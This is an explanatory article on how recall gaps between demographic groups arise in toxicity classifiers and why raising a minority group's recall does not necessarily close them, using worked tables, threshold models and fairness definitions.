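# Recall gaps between demographic groups in toxicity classifiers, and whether raising a minority's recall closes them

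## What is a recall gap in a toxicity classifier?

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, insulting or hateful. Publishers and platforms use these models to sort through far more comments than their moderators could read. A classifier may catch most of the abuse aimed at one demographic group but much less of the abuse aimed at another. The share it catches is its recall, and the difference in recall between the two groups is the recall gap. People who want to address the gap usually aim either to catch more of the abuse that a minority group faces or to make the groups' recall equal. Achieving the first aim does not necessarily achieve the second.

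### From a score to a decision

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Developers train a model like this on comments that people have rated, adjusting it until its scores track the ratings. The trained model then gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, describes this score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. A comment scored 0.9 is therefore more likely to strike a reader as toxic than one scored 0.6, but the scores don't measure how nasty either comment is.

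To turn scores into decisions, whoever runs the site has to pick a threshold, the score above which a post is flagged. According to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the commenting software Talk has a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second version is still above the threshold, the software holds it for a moderator.

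Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its successors work in much the same way. OpenAI offers a free moderation model that returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of several categories, such as harassment and hate. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic block. General-purpose language models can also classify toxicity, but how many comments they flag can depend heavily on the threshold. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B to judge 1.25 million news comments and used the probability it gave to the answers "toxic" and "very toxic" as a score. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 57% of the comments, whereas human raters had called 7.6% of them toxic. Yue and Vance also applied a higher threshold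 to the same scores, so that the model flagged only as many comments as the raters had.

### Counting the errors

Take an invented classifier at one fixed threshold, and suppose that people have already labelled every post as toxic or harmless.

| Posts that concern | Toxic | Toxic and flagged | Toxic and missed | Harmless | Harmless but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 9,000 | 450 |
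| Minority group | 100 | 60 | 40 | 900 | 90 |
| Both | 1,100 | 860 | 240 | 9,900 | 540 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags. It is 80% for the majority group (800 of 1,000) and 60% for the minority group (60 of 100). The miss rate, or false negative rate, is one minus recall, so it is 20% for the majority group and 40% for the minority group. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags. It is 5% for the majority group (450 of 9,000) and 10% for the minority group (90 of 900).

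The recall gap is the majority group's recall minus the minority group's, in percentage points. Here it is 20 points. Overall recall barely reflects the gap. It is 860 of 1,100, or 78.2%, close to the majority's 80%, because ten of every eleven toxic posts concern the majority group. If the classifier missed every toxic post about the minority group, overall recall would still be 72.7%.

The recall gap depends on both the classifier and the threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so each group's recall and false positive rate either rise or stay the same. The gap disappears when the threshold is low enough to flag everything, which gives both groups 100% recall, or high enough to flag nothing, which gives both 0%. Evaluators therefore also use ranking metrics, which do not depend on any one threshold.

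### Where the labelled posts come from

Two collections supply much of the evidence on this subject. The larger is Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments from news sites. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released 1.8 million of these comments with toxicity ratings from paid crowd workers. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which identities the comment refers to, choosing from a list that covers gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability. About 8% of the comments are toxic. Yue and Vance follow the usual rule that a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Two thirds of the comments have only four raters, so two votes are enough to label them toxic.

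The collection is large, but an evaluator looking for toxic comments about one minority will find few. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, drew a test set of 20,000 comments from the collection. Only 146 of them counted as mentioning Black people, and fewer than 50 of those were toxic. If there were 40 toxic comments, each one the classifier missed would lower recall by 2.5 percentage points.

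*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a deliberately small, artificial set of 3,728 short test cases. They are sorted into 29 tests, 18 of hateful content and 11 of harmless content that resembles it. For example, "I hate immigrants" is matched with "I love immigrants". Most cases come from templates with a blank for the group, filled in turn with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Since the sentences are otherwise identical, a difference in recall between groups on these templates has to come from the identity term. In Civil Comments it could also come from the posts, because abuse of one group may be subtler or worse spelled than abuse of another. However, the test cases are less realistic than real posts, and Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a particular weakness is absent. *Multilingual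 HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages.

### Whose group?

"Group" has three meanings in this literature, and mixing them up leads to wrong conclusions about who gets hurt.

Most studies use "group" to mean the targeted group, the people a post is about or aimed at. Even this definition is somewhat loose. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, put a comment in the religion group if it mentions any religion, partly because they knew nothing about who wrote it. A toxic comment that mentions Muslims may attack them, or it may defend them by attacking a politician. HateCheck has less of this problem, because its hateful templates attack the group they name.

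In other studies, "group" means the speaker group, that of the person who wrote the post. Researchers seldom know that either, and often guess it from dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared posts in African American English with posts in standard American English and found that harmless posts in African American English were flagged at a higher rate at every threshold except the extremes.

The people who label comments decide which ones count as "truly toxic", and they often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some form of disagreement. Some of this disagreement follows group lines. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used removal judgments from 16,221 Americans on about 102,000 comments to simulate moderation by teams of 20. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided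 whether it stayed up. Chen and Lee then measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men in the pool of moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

Raters from outside a targeted group can see either less harm or more harm than insiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, but higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Either difference changes the measured recall. Suppose members of the minority group in the table would call 120 posts toxic instead of 100, and the classifier flags none of the extra 20. Its recall is then 50% by their labels instead of 60%, and no one could tell this from the original labels.

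*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) links a high miss rate to users left unprotected from hate speech, and a high false positive rate to users who lose the chance to express themselves. Low recall therefore mainly harms the targeted group, while wrongful flags mainly harm speakers. These groups often overlap because people talk about themselves. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) gives as an example of a false positive a sentence that begins "Gay people are awesome". Gay users are among the most likely to write such sentences, so a classifier that reacts to the word "gay" will suppress their posts along with the abuse aimed at them.

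### Minority groups and minority classes

In machine learning, the "minority class" is the rarer label in a data set, not a group of people. Toxic posts are rare, so the toxic label is usually the minority class. When Röttger and colleagues trained two classifiers on data sets in which only 5% to 6% of posts were hateful, they gave extra weight to the "hateful minority class". This weighting penalizes a classifier more for missing any hateful post, whomever it targets. A classifier with better recall on the minority class may therefore catch more abuse of every demographic group without narrowing the gaps between them.

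Benchmarks define groups by identity and label together, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst-performing group is harmless Civil Comments posts that mention Black people. Accuracy on this group is 44.0%, so the false positive rate is 56%. Neither figure measures recall, although a reader could easily mistake "worst-group accuracy" for a measure of how well the classifier protects its worst-served group.

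Here the majority group is the demographic group that the data represent better, and the minority group is the other one. These labels usually match the groups' standing in society, but not always. For example, Borkan and colleagues counted 10,997 comments that refer to homosexual people and 1,291 that refer to heterosexual people, presumably because writers rarely mention what they take for granted.

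### Compared with whom?

A recall gap compares one group with a reference, and researchers choose different references. Some use a dominant group. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 1,000 comments that mention Black people with 1,000 that mention White people. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use all the other groups. For each HateCheck template, they subtract the average error for the six other groups from the error for the group they are measuring, then average over templates. By this measure, one current language model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about the other groups. Surana compares each identity with comments that mention no identity, and Borkan and colleagues compare it with the rest of the data, which they call the background. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021),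 in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, measure how far each group's rate is from the overall rate.

The size of the gap depends on the comparison group. The minority group in the table has a recall of 60%, which is 20 points below the majority group's. The gap to overall recall is 18.2 points, because the overall figure includes the minority group's own posts. If the classifier catches 70% of the toxic posts that mention no group, the gap measured against those posts is 10 points. If there is also a third group with a recall of 50%, the gap to the average of the other two groups (80% and 50%) is 5 points. Two studies of the same classifier that use different comparison groups can therefore report different gaps, or opposite trends, without either having made a mistake.

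### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

The formal versions of "no gap" come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y = 1 for a post that is truly toxic and Y = 0 for a harmless one, Ŷ = 1 if the classifier flags it, and A for the group, with 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. Equal opportunity requires the same recall in both groups:

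Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The recall gap is the left side minus the right. Equalized odds is stricter and requires the same false positive rate as well:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The classifier in the table fails both tests, with a gap of 20 points in recall and 5 points in false positive rate. Single-number summaries of equalized odds can hide these separate gaps. Baldini and colleagues report the larger of the two differences, which here would be 20, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues add the two kinds of difference together. A change in either summary is not enough to tell whether recall changed.

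Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives to demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of posts in every group. They objected that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In Civil Comments, for example, 28% of the comments that refer to homosexual people are toxic, compared with 15% of those that refer to men. A classifier that made no errors would flag the two sets at different rates, which violates demographic parity but satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

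Equal opportunity applies somewhat differently to toxic posts than to lending, their running example. There, Y = 1 means that a person would repay a loan, which they described as the "advantaged" outcome, and equal opportunity gives creditworthy people in each group the same chance of getting the loan. The person the lender judges is also the person who benefits. A toxicity classifier judges a speaker's post, but a correct flag benefits the people the post attacks. Equal recall across targeted groups is therefore a matter of equal protection, while equal false positive rates, which equalized odds also requires, concern the freedom to speak about each group without interference.

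Both criteria limit how much a classifier's rates can differ between groups, but not how high or low those rates are. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor that gives every case the same answer trivially satisfies equalized odds. Pruksachatkun and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of the difference in recall, on which a classifier that detects no toxic text for any group gets a perfect score of zero.

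## Does raising the minority's recall close the gap?

Raising the minority group's recall narrows the gap only if the majority group's recall rises by less. Write R₀ for the majority group's recall, R₁ for the minority group's recall and G for the gap, so that G = R₀ − R₁. When someone changes the classifier or its threshold,

change in G = (change in R₀) − (change in R₁)

If recall rises by 10 points for the minority group and 11 points for the majority group, the gap widens by one point, even though the classifier catches more of the abuse aimed at both groups.

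In *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017) use the same subtraction to compare two ways of predicting which defendants will reoffend: the commercial COMPAS score and a count of prior offences. For each, they take the difference between Black and White defendants' false positive rates, then subtract one difference from the other. They keep the sign of each difference because the two models could disadvantage different groups.

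The sign of the gap matters for recall too. Suppose recall is 80% for the majority group and 60% for the minority group, and a new classifier raises the minority's recall to 100% without changing the majority's. The gap goes from 20 points to −20, so a report that gives only its size will show no change. The size of the gap shrinks only when the minority's gain exceeds the majority's by less than twice the original gap, or 40 points in this example.

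Some toxicity research reports only the size of the recall gap. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, 2023) uses the absolute difference in recall between marginalized and non-marginalized groups. For a toxicity classifier built on the language model BERT, the gap for gender was 11.1 points on the original test set and 3.6 points on a version balanced by swapping the identities mentioned in the comments. These figures don't show whether the same gender had the lower recall both times.

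### Four possible outcomes

All four cases below start from a recall of 80% for the majority group and 60% for the minority group.

| Case | Majority recall | Minority recall | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 60% | – | – | 20 points |
| A | 80% | 75% | 0 | 15 | 5 points |
| B | 90% | 70% | 10 | 10 | 20 points |
| C | 95% | 70% | 15 | 10 | 25 points |
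| D | 60% | 60% | −20 | 0 | 0 points |

In case A, only the minority group gains, so the gap shrinks by the full 15 points. In case B, both groups gain 10 points, so the gap stays the same. In case C, the minority group gains as much as in case B, but the majority group gains more, so the gap widens.

Cases B and C are easy to produce, since lowering the threshold can raise every group's recall at once. To account for this, *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to find rare kinds of document, reports recall separately for subgroups that were missing from the first batch of labelled examples and for subgroups that were present. If it reported recall only for the missing subgroups, a rise could just mean that the classifier had started to flag more of everything.

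Case D is levelling down. If there are 1,000 toxic posts about the majority group and 100 about the minority group, the classifier now misses 200 more posts about the majority and still misses the same 40 about the minority. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term more broadly, for any equalizing that makes the better-served group worse off, even if the other group gains, so moving both groups to 70% recall would count. The paper points out that equalizing recall with the smallest loss of accuracy involves both raising one group's recall and lowering the other's. Here "levelling down" means only cases like D, where the minority group gains nothing.

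Case D is the best of the four if judged by the gap alone. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) ran into this problem in *Cascaded Debiasing*, which tested nine fairness methods, singly and in 50 combinations, on classifiers for four tabular data sets, none of them about toxicity. In one data set, the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, so a miss was a high earner classified as a low earner. Thirteen of the methods and combinations shrank the gap in miss rates between men and women, but only three of them lowered the miss rate for both. The other ten raised it for men, women or both. Ghai and colleagues conclude that existing group measures are "indifferent to how disparity is reduced". The proportion of ten in 13 may not hold for toxicity classifiers, but a recall gap would hide the same kind of loss.

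Ghai and colleagues call for measures that favour methods which leave no group worse off. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score that combines how well a classifier does for the worst-served group with how that compares to the best-served group. Its motivating example resembles case C. One classifier has recalls of 60% and 50% for its best- and worst-served groups, and another has 95% and 65%. The second is better for both groups, yet a common measure based on the ratio of the two recalls rates it as less fair. The proposed score can rank the second classifier as fairer, depending on a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets. The user still has to decide how much a smaller gap matters compared with better protection.

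### Did the gap narrow in case B?

The answer depends on how we measure the gap. So far we have used the difference in recall. We could also divide the minority group's recall by the majority's, or divide the minority group's miss rate by the majority's. When the two groups have equal recall, the difference is 0 and both ratios are 1.

| Measure | Start | Case B | Minority gain needed to keep it constant if the majority gains 10 points |
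|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in recall | 20 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of recalls | 0.75 | 0.78 | 7.5 points |
| Ratio of miss rates | 2 | 3 | 20 points |

So case B is no change by the first measure, an improvement by the second and a clear deterioration by the third. By all three measures, A is an improvement, C is a deterioration and D is perfect equality.

If a woman in the minority group and a man in the majority group are each the target of 100 abusive posts, the difference in recall is how many more of those posts the classifier misses for her than for him, which is 20 both before and after. The ratio of recalls compares the posts it catches. For every 100 it catches for him, it used to catch 75 for her and now catches 78. The ratio of miss rates compares the posts it misses. She used to see two abusive posts for each one he saw, and now she sees three. None of the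 three measures includes the number of abusive posts she sees, which has fallen from 40 to 30 and is probably what she cares about most.

When both groups gain the same number of points, the ratio of recalls moves towards 1, while the ratio of miss rates moves away from 1. If both groups gain another 10 points after case B, their recalls are 100% and 80%. The difference is still 20 points and the ratio of recalls is 0.80, but every toxic post the classifier misses now concerns the minority group. That ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule from US employment law. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, the rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact, and fairness researchers have since adopted it as a general convention.

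Even definitions from a single paper can show the same gap both narrowing and widening. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) expresses every group measure as a ratio. It defines equal opportunity as a ratio of recalls, and equalized odds as a pair of ratios, one of false positive rates and one of miss rates. When recalls are equal, miss rates are too, so the recall and miss-rate ratios reach 1 together. Until then, one can move closer to 1 while the other moves further away. In case B, equal opportunity improves while the miss-rate half of equalized odds gets worse.

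Something similar happens in real hate speech data. Maheshwari and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets grouped by their writers' age, race, gender and country. With ordinary training, recall was 96% for the best-served group and 77% for the worst-served. With Fair MixUp, which also trains on blends of examples from different groups, recall was 98% and 84%. The difference fell from 19 to 14 points, and the ratio of recalls rose from 0.80 to 0.86. However, the ratio of miss rates worsened from about 5.8 to 8. This last change is uncertain because the best-served group's miss rate with Fair MixUp was only 2%. If it were 3%, the ratio would have improved to about 5.3.

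Public health researchers had this argument earlier. In *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005) compared the share of American women aged 40 and over who had had a mammogram in the past two years. Between 1990 and 1998, it rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among non-Hispanic White women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The absolute gap barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but the relative gap in having a mammogram shrank from 16.6% to 13.0%, while the relative gap in not having one grew from 13.7% to 19.6%. Keppel and colleagues recommend reporting both absolute and relative disparities, and always counting the bad outcome when comparing relative disparities across health indicators. For a toxicity classifier, that would mean the miss rate.

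Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, objects that choosing to compare rates of the bad outcome does not solve the problem, because both ratios tend to shift whenever an outcome becomes rarer. In his example, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail a test. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the advantaged group fail, and scores follow a normal distribution, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail. The ratio of the disadvantaged group's failure rate to the advantaged group's rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of the advantaged group's pass rate to the disadvantaged group's falls from 1.27 to 1.09, even though no one's scores have changed. Lowering a toxicity threshold, like lowering the pass mark, can improve one ratio and worsen the other without making the classifier any better at recognizing abuse of either group. Toxicity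 scores need not follow a normal distribution, however, so the ratios may not always move this way.

Maheshwari and colleagues prefer ratios because they don't depend on the overall level of recall. Judged by the difference, a classifier with recalls of 2% and 1% looks much fairer than one with 20% and 10%, although in both the worse-served group gets half as much protection as the other. This criticism of the difference is fair, but it depends on comparing recalls rather than miss rates. The miss rates are nearly equal for the first classifier, at 98% and 99%, and are 80% and 90% for the second.

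None of these measures is right for every purpose, but a paper that reports both groups' recalls lets readers calculate whichever they need. A ratio alone provides much less information. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports that a classifier's false positive rate was 5.3 times as high for one group as for everyone else, but withholds the underlying rates as sensitive. The ratio would be the same for rates of 5.3% and 1% as for 53% and 10%.

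### More than two groups

Comparing several minority groups usually means reducing a list of recalls to one or two numbers. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected five formulas for doing so from research papers and fairness software. The largest pairwise gap, which is the highest recall minus the lowest, is among the most common. Another approach is to average the gaps. Worst-group recall is the lowest recall of any group, regardless of the gaps.

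These summaries can move in different directions. Take an invented classifier that serves a majority group and three minority groups, P, Q and R, and two possible changes to it:

| | Majority | P | Q | R | Largest pairwise gap | Average gap to the majority | Worst-group recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 20 points | 13.3 points | 60% |
| First change | 90% | 88% | 88% | 65% | 25 points | 9.7 points | 65% |
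| Second change | 75% | 72% | 72% | 58% | 17 points | 7.7 points | 58% |

The first change widens the largest gap but improves the other two numbers, because P and Q almost catch up with the majority group while R gains only five points. The second change narrows both gaps but leaves R less protected than it was at the start.

The average gap also depends on the reference point it is measured from. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness in speech recognition, describes an average of each group's distance from the mean of all groups. By that formula, the first change above raises the average distance from 5 to 8.9 points. Keppel and colleagues found a real example in the percentage of mothers who had no prenatal care in the first three months of pregnancy. The average disparity was larger in Mississippi than in Maine (10.8 points against 8.0) when measured from the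 ethnic group with the best rate, but larger in Maine (7.7 points against 5.7) when measured from each state's overall rate.

When a category contains several marginalized groups, such as Asian and Black people, Elsafoury and colleagues average those groups' recalls and compare the average with the recall for White people. Recalls of 50% and 90% would therefore give the same result as two recalls of 70%.

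Worst-group recall has a different weakness because the worst group can change. Suppose the two lowest recalls are 60% and 65%, and a new classifier raises only the first, to 85%. Worst-group recall rises by just five points, to the second group's 65%, although the first group gained 25. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found this effect when testing prompts for toxicity detection in several languages. The lowest score did not reflect an improvement for Amharic. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that started with the lowest recall.

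### Why worst-group scores and gaps don't translate

Fairness researchers who use the Civil Comments data usually report a gap between groups, while robustness researchers usually report worst-group accuracy. Robustness researchers want a model to keep performing well if the mix of groups changes, for instance because a news event brings many comments about one religion. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) calculates accuracy for each group and takes the lowest. It also uses that figure on held-out data to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training.

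Neither worst-group recall nor the gap determines the other. Cases B and C have the same worst-group recall, 70%, but gaps of 20 and 25 points. The starting point and case B both have a 20-point gap, but their worst-group recalls are 60% and 70%. A robustness researcher would therefore call B and C equally good improvements and D no improvement. A fairness researcher who looked only at the gap would rank D first, see no progress in B and consider C a setback.

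Worst-group accuracy, the measure robustness researchers use, also reflects an idea of fairness. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) equates it with max-min fairness, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off group fares. So when one paper reports that a method made a classifier fairer and another reports that a similar method did not, the two methods may have had the same effect, measured in different ways.

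*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses "gap" to mean average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, and treats a smaller gap as fairer. Compared with ordinary training on Civil Comments, its method raised worst-group accuracy by 49.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points. The gap therefore shrank by 55.7 points, 6.3 of which came from the drop in average accuracy.

Even the 49.4 points may not reflect recall, because the paper divides the comments into 16 slices by identity and label, and the worst slice may consist of harmless comments, as it did in *Fisher-Glass Learning*. Accuracy on slices divided by identity alone would not measure recall either. If 10% of the comments about a group are toxic, a classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 90% for that group and a recall of zero.

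Readers need each group's recall to connect the two kinds of research. With two groups, they can calculate both recalls from worst-group recall and the recall gap, as long as they know which group has the lower recall. With more groups, they need the full list. Papers often leave results for each group out of the main tables. For example, *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) reports overall and worst-group accuracy in its main table and each group's accuracy in an appendix.

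## Why does the majority group often gain too?

A change meant to raise recall for the minority group usually raises it for the majority too, because the same classifier scores posts about both. The groups share a threshold, so an operator who lowers it for one lowers it for the other. Training on posts about one group also helps with posts about the other, because an insult the classifier learns from posts about Muslims is usually an insult in posts about Christians too.

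### One threshold for both groups

A simple model shows the effect of a shared threshold. It uses raw scores, which can take any value. Many classifiers convert these to scores between 0 and 1, but this doesn't change the order of the posts. Suppose that toxic posts about the majority group have a mean score of 2, toxic posts about the minority group have a mean of 1, and harmless posts about either group have a mean of 0. Each set of scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Toxic posts about the minority are therefore harder to distinguish from harmless posts by their scores.

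| Threshold | Majority recall | Minority recall | Recall gap | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 24 points | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38 points | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 24 points | 30.9% |
| −0.5 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6 points | 69.1% |

The minority's recall rises at every step, but the gap widens at the first step, returns to 24 points at the second and becomes small only when the majority's recall is close to 100%. An operator who starts at a threshold of 2.5 and wants a smaller gap has to lower it below 0.5, where the classifier flags almost a third of all harmless posts. If 8% of posts are toxic, as in Civil Comments, about four in five of the flagged posts would then be harmless.

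To see why the gap behaves like this, let f₀(t) be the density of the majority's toxic posts at score t, and f₁(t) the density of the minority's. If the operator lowers the threshold from t by a small amount d, each group's recall rises by the share of its toxic posts that score between t − d and t, which is roughly its density times d. So

change in G ≈ (f₀(t) − f₁(t)) × d

A slightly lower threshold raises each group's recall by the share of its toxic posts that score between the new and old thresholds. The gap widens when that share is larger for the majority and narrows when it is larger for the minority. In the table, the gap is widest at a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the means, because the two densities are equal there. Moving the threshold from 2.5 to 2.4 adds 3.6 points to the majority's recall and 1.4 to the minority's. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 1.2 points for the majority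 and 3.4 for the minority.

The rule compares shares of each group's toxic posts, not the number of posts. With 1,000 toxic posts about the majority and 100 about the minority, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 catches about 12 more posts about the majority and only three or four more about the minority, yet the gap shrinks. The rule also holds for scores that don't follow a normal distribution, although the gap may then widen and narrow several times as the threshold falls.

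The gap closes at low thresholds because the majority's recall has little room to rise. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 6.7% of the majority's toxic posts, so no further change can raise the majority's recall by more than 6.7 points. Because recall can't exceed 100%, the gap can't exceed the minority's miss rate, so a high enough minority recall guarantees a small gap. However, the ratio of the two groups' miss rates grows from 1.3 at the highest threshold to 10.8 at the lowest.

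### A gap without a difference in ranking

In this model, the classifier is worse at ranking the minority's posts, meaning it less often scores a toxic post above a harmless one. But a shared threshold can produce the same recall gap even when the classifier ranks both groups' posts equally well. Suppose that harmless posts about the minority have a mean score of −1 instead of 0. Each group's toxic posts now score two points above its harmless ones on average. Recall at every threshold is the same as in the table, but the minority's false positive rate is lower than the majority's.

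*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls the general problem infra-marginality. Groups usually have different distributions of risk scores, so one threshold usually gives them different error rates. Different error rates therefore don't prove that anyone applied a stricter standard to one group.

There is good evidence of this outside toxicity detection. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models that detect findings in chest X-rays, each with one threshold for all patients. They measured ranking with the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, they found no statistically significant race difference in AUROC for any model. But the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107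 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital, and six at the second.

Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race difference in recall within either hospital, though the group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest recall. They warn that a nonsignificant difference is not evidence of equal performance, particularly in small groups.

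A project in Johnson County, Kansas, did find a recall gap. It used a model to predict who would return to jail, so that a mental health team could contact them first. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ranking curves for different racial groups looked similar among the highest scores. Yet among people who returned to jail, the model had selected white people at a 50% higher rate than non-white people.

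### Adding toxic posts about the minority

Developers can also add training examples of the abuse the classifier misses. The majority can gain from this too, although it looks more targeted than lowering the threshold. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) work out when such additions narrow the recall gap. Their theory covers any classifier with two groups and two labels.

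The training data can be divided into four cells: toxic posts about the majority (A+), harmless posts about the majority (A−), toxic posts about the minority (B+) and harmless posts about the minority (B−). Two kinds of imbalance between these cells can cause a recall gap. Prevalence imbalance means that a smaller share of the posts about the minority are toxic than of the posts about the majority. Group-size imbalance means that there are fewer posts about the minority. In both cases, the classifier fits its boundary mainly to the cells other than B+, and the boundary can cut through B+.

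Adding examples to B+ moves the boundary. Consider all posts with the same features, which for text means roughly the same wording. The classifier estimates their odds of being toxic by dividing the weight of the toxic training posts with those features by the weight of the harmless ones. If a developer multiplies the toxic posts about the minority by m, only that part of the numerator grows. Write ω for the minority's share of the toxic posts with those features. The odds are then multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ω, so

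new log-odds − old log-odds = log(1 + (m − 1)ω)

Suppose the classifier gives a certain wording a 40% chance of being toxic and flags posts at 50% or above. The developer then triples the number of toxic posts about the minority in the training data.

| Minority's share of toxic posts with this wording | Odds multiplied by | New probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 66.7% | Yes |
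| 50% | 2 | 57.1% | Yes |
| 10% | 1.2 | 44.4% | No |
| 0% | 1 | 40% | No |

In the second row, half of the toxic posts that the classifier newly catches are about the majority. The developer added no toxic posts about the majority, but that group still gains because people use the same words to attack both groups.

The shift in log-odds is never negative, so every post that the classifier flagged before stays flagged, and it may flag others. Neither group's recall can therefore fall. Neither group's false positive rate can fall either, because harmless posts that were flagged also stay flagged.

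Call the newly flagged region D. Each group's recall rises by the share of its toxic posts that lie in D, which gives

change in G = (share of the majority's toxic posts in D) − (share of the minority's toxic posts in D)

So the gap narrows only if D contains a larger share of the minority's toxic posts than of the majority's. This is the same as the threshold rule, with D in place of the band of scores just below the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 toxic posts about the majority and 100 about the minority. If D contains 60 of the majority posts and 12 of the minority posts, recall rises by 6 points for the majority and 12 for the minority, and the gap narrows by 6 points. If D contains 60 majority posts but only 5 minority posts, the gap widens by one point, even though every added example was about the minority.

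How much the majority gains depends on how well the classifier can tell which group a post is about. Posts often name their target, so an ideal classifier with unlimited data could treat "Muslims are vermin" and "Christians are vermin" as unrelated, and extra examples of the first would not affect how it classifies the second. Real classifiers generalize from one to the other, which makes them useful for wording they have never seen and also spreads the gain to both groups.

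### What the theory assumes

Ma and colleagues prove that balancing the two groups' shares of toxic posts narrows the gap, but only under certain assumptions. The most important one, boundary dominance, concerns the toxic posts just below the boundary. For every kind of post there, the minority's share of the toxic posts has to exceed its share of all toxic posts by at least some margin κ. They also assume that the majority's recall is still at least as high as the minority's after balancing, so that the gap doesn't reverse, and that enough toxic posts lie near the boundary for a shift to matter. The gap then shrinks by at least

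(κ × c) / (a × b) × log(1 + (OR − 1)(b + κ))

Here a and b are the majority's and minority's shares of all toxic posts, and c is the minimum density of toxic posts per unit of log-odds just below the boundary. OR is the majority's odds of a post being toxic divided by the minority's. If κ = 0.1, c = 0.1, a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and OR = 2, the guaranteed reduction is 1.6 percentage points. This is a lower bound, so the actual reduction may be much larger.

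This proof depends mostly on boundary dominance, which comes close to assuming that the minority has more to gain. In the score model above, boundary dominance fails at every threshold of 1.5 or higher, where the majority has at least as large a share of its toxic posts just below the threshold. So a developer would have to check whether the condition holds on the data at hand.

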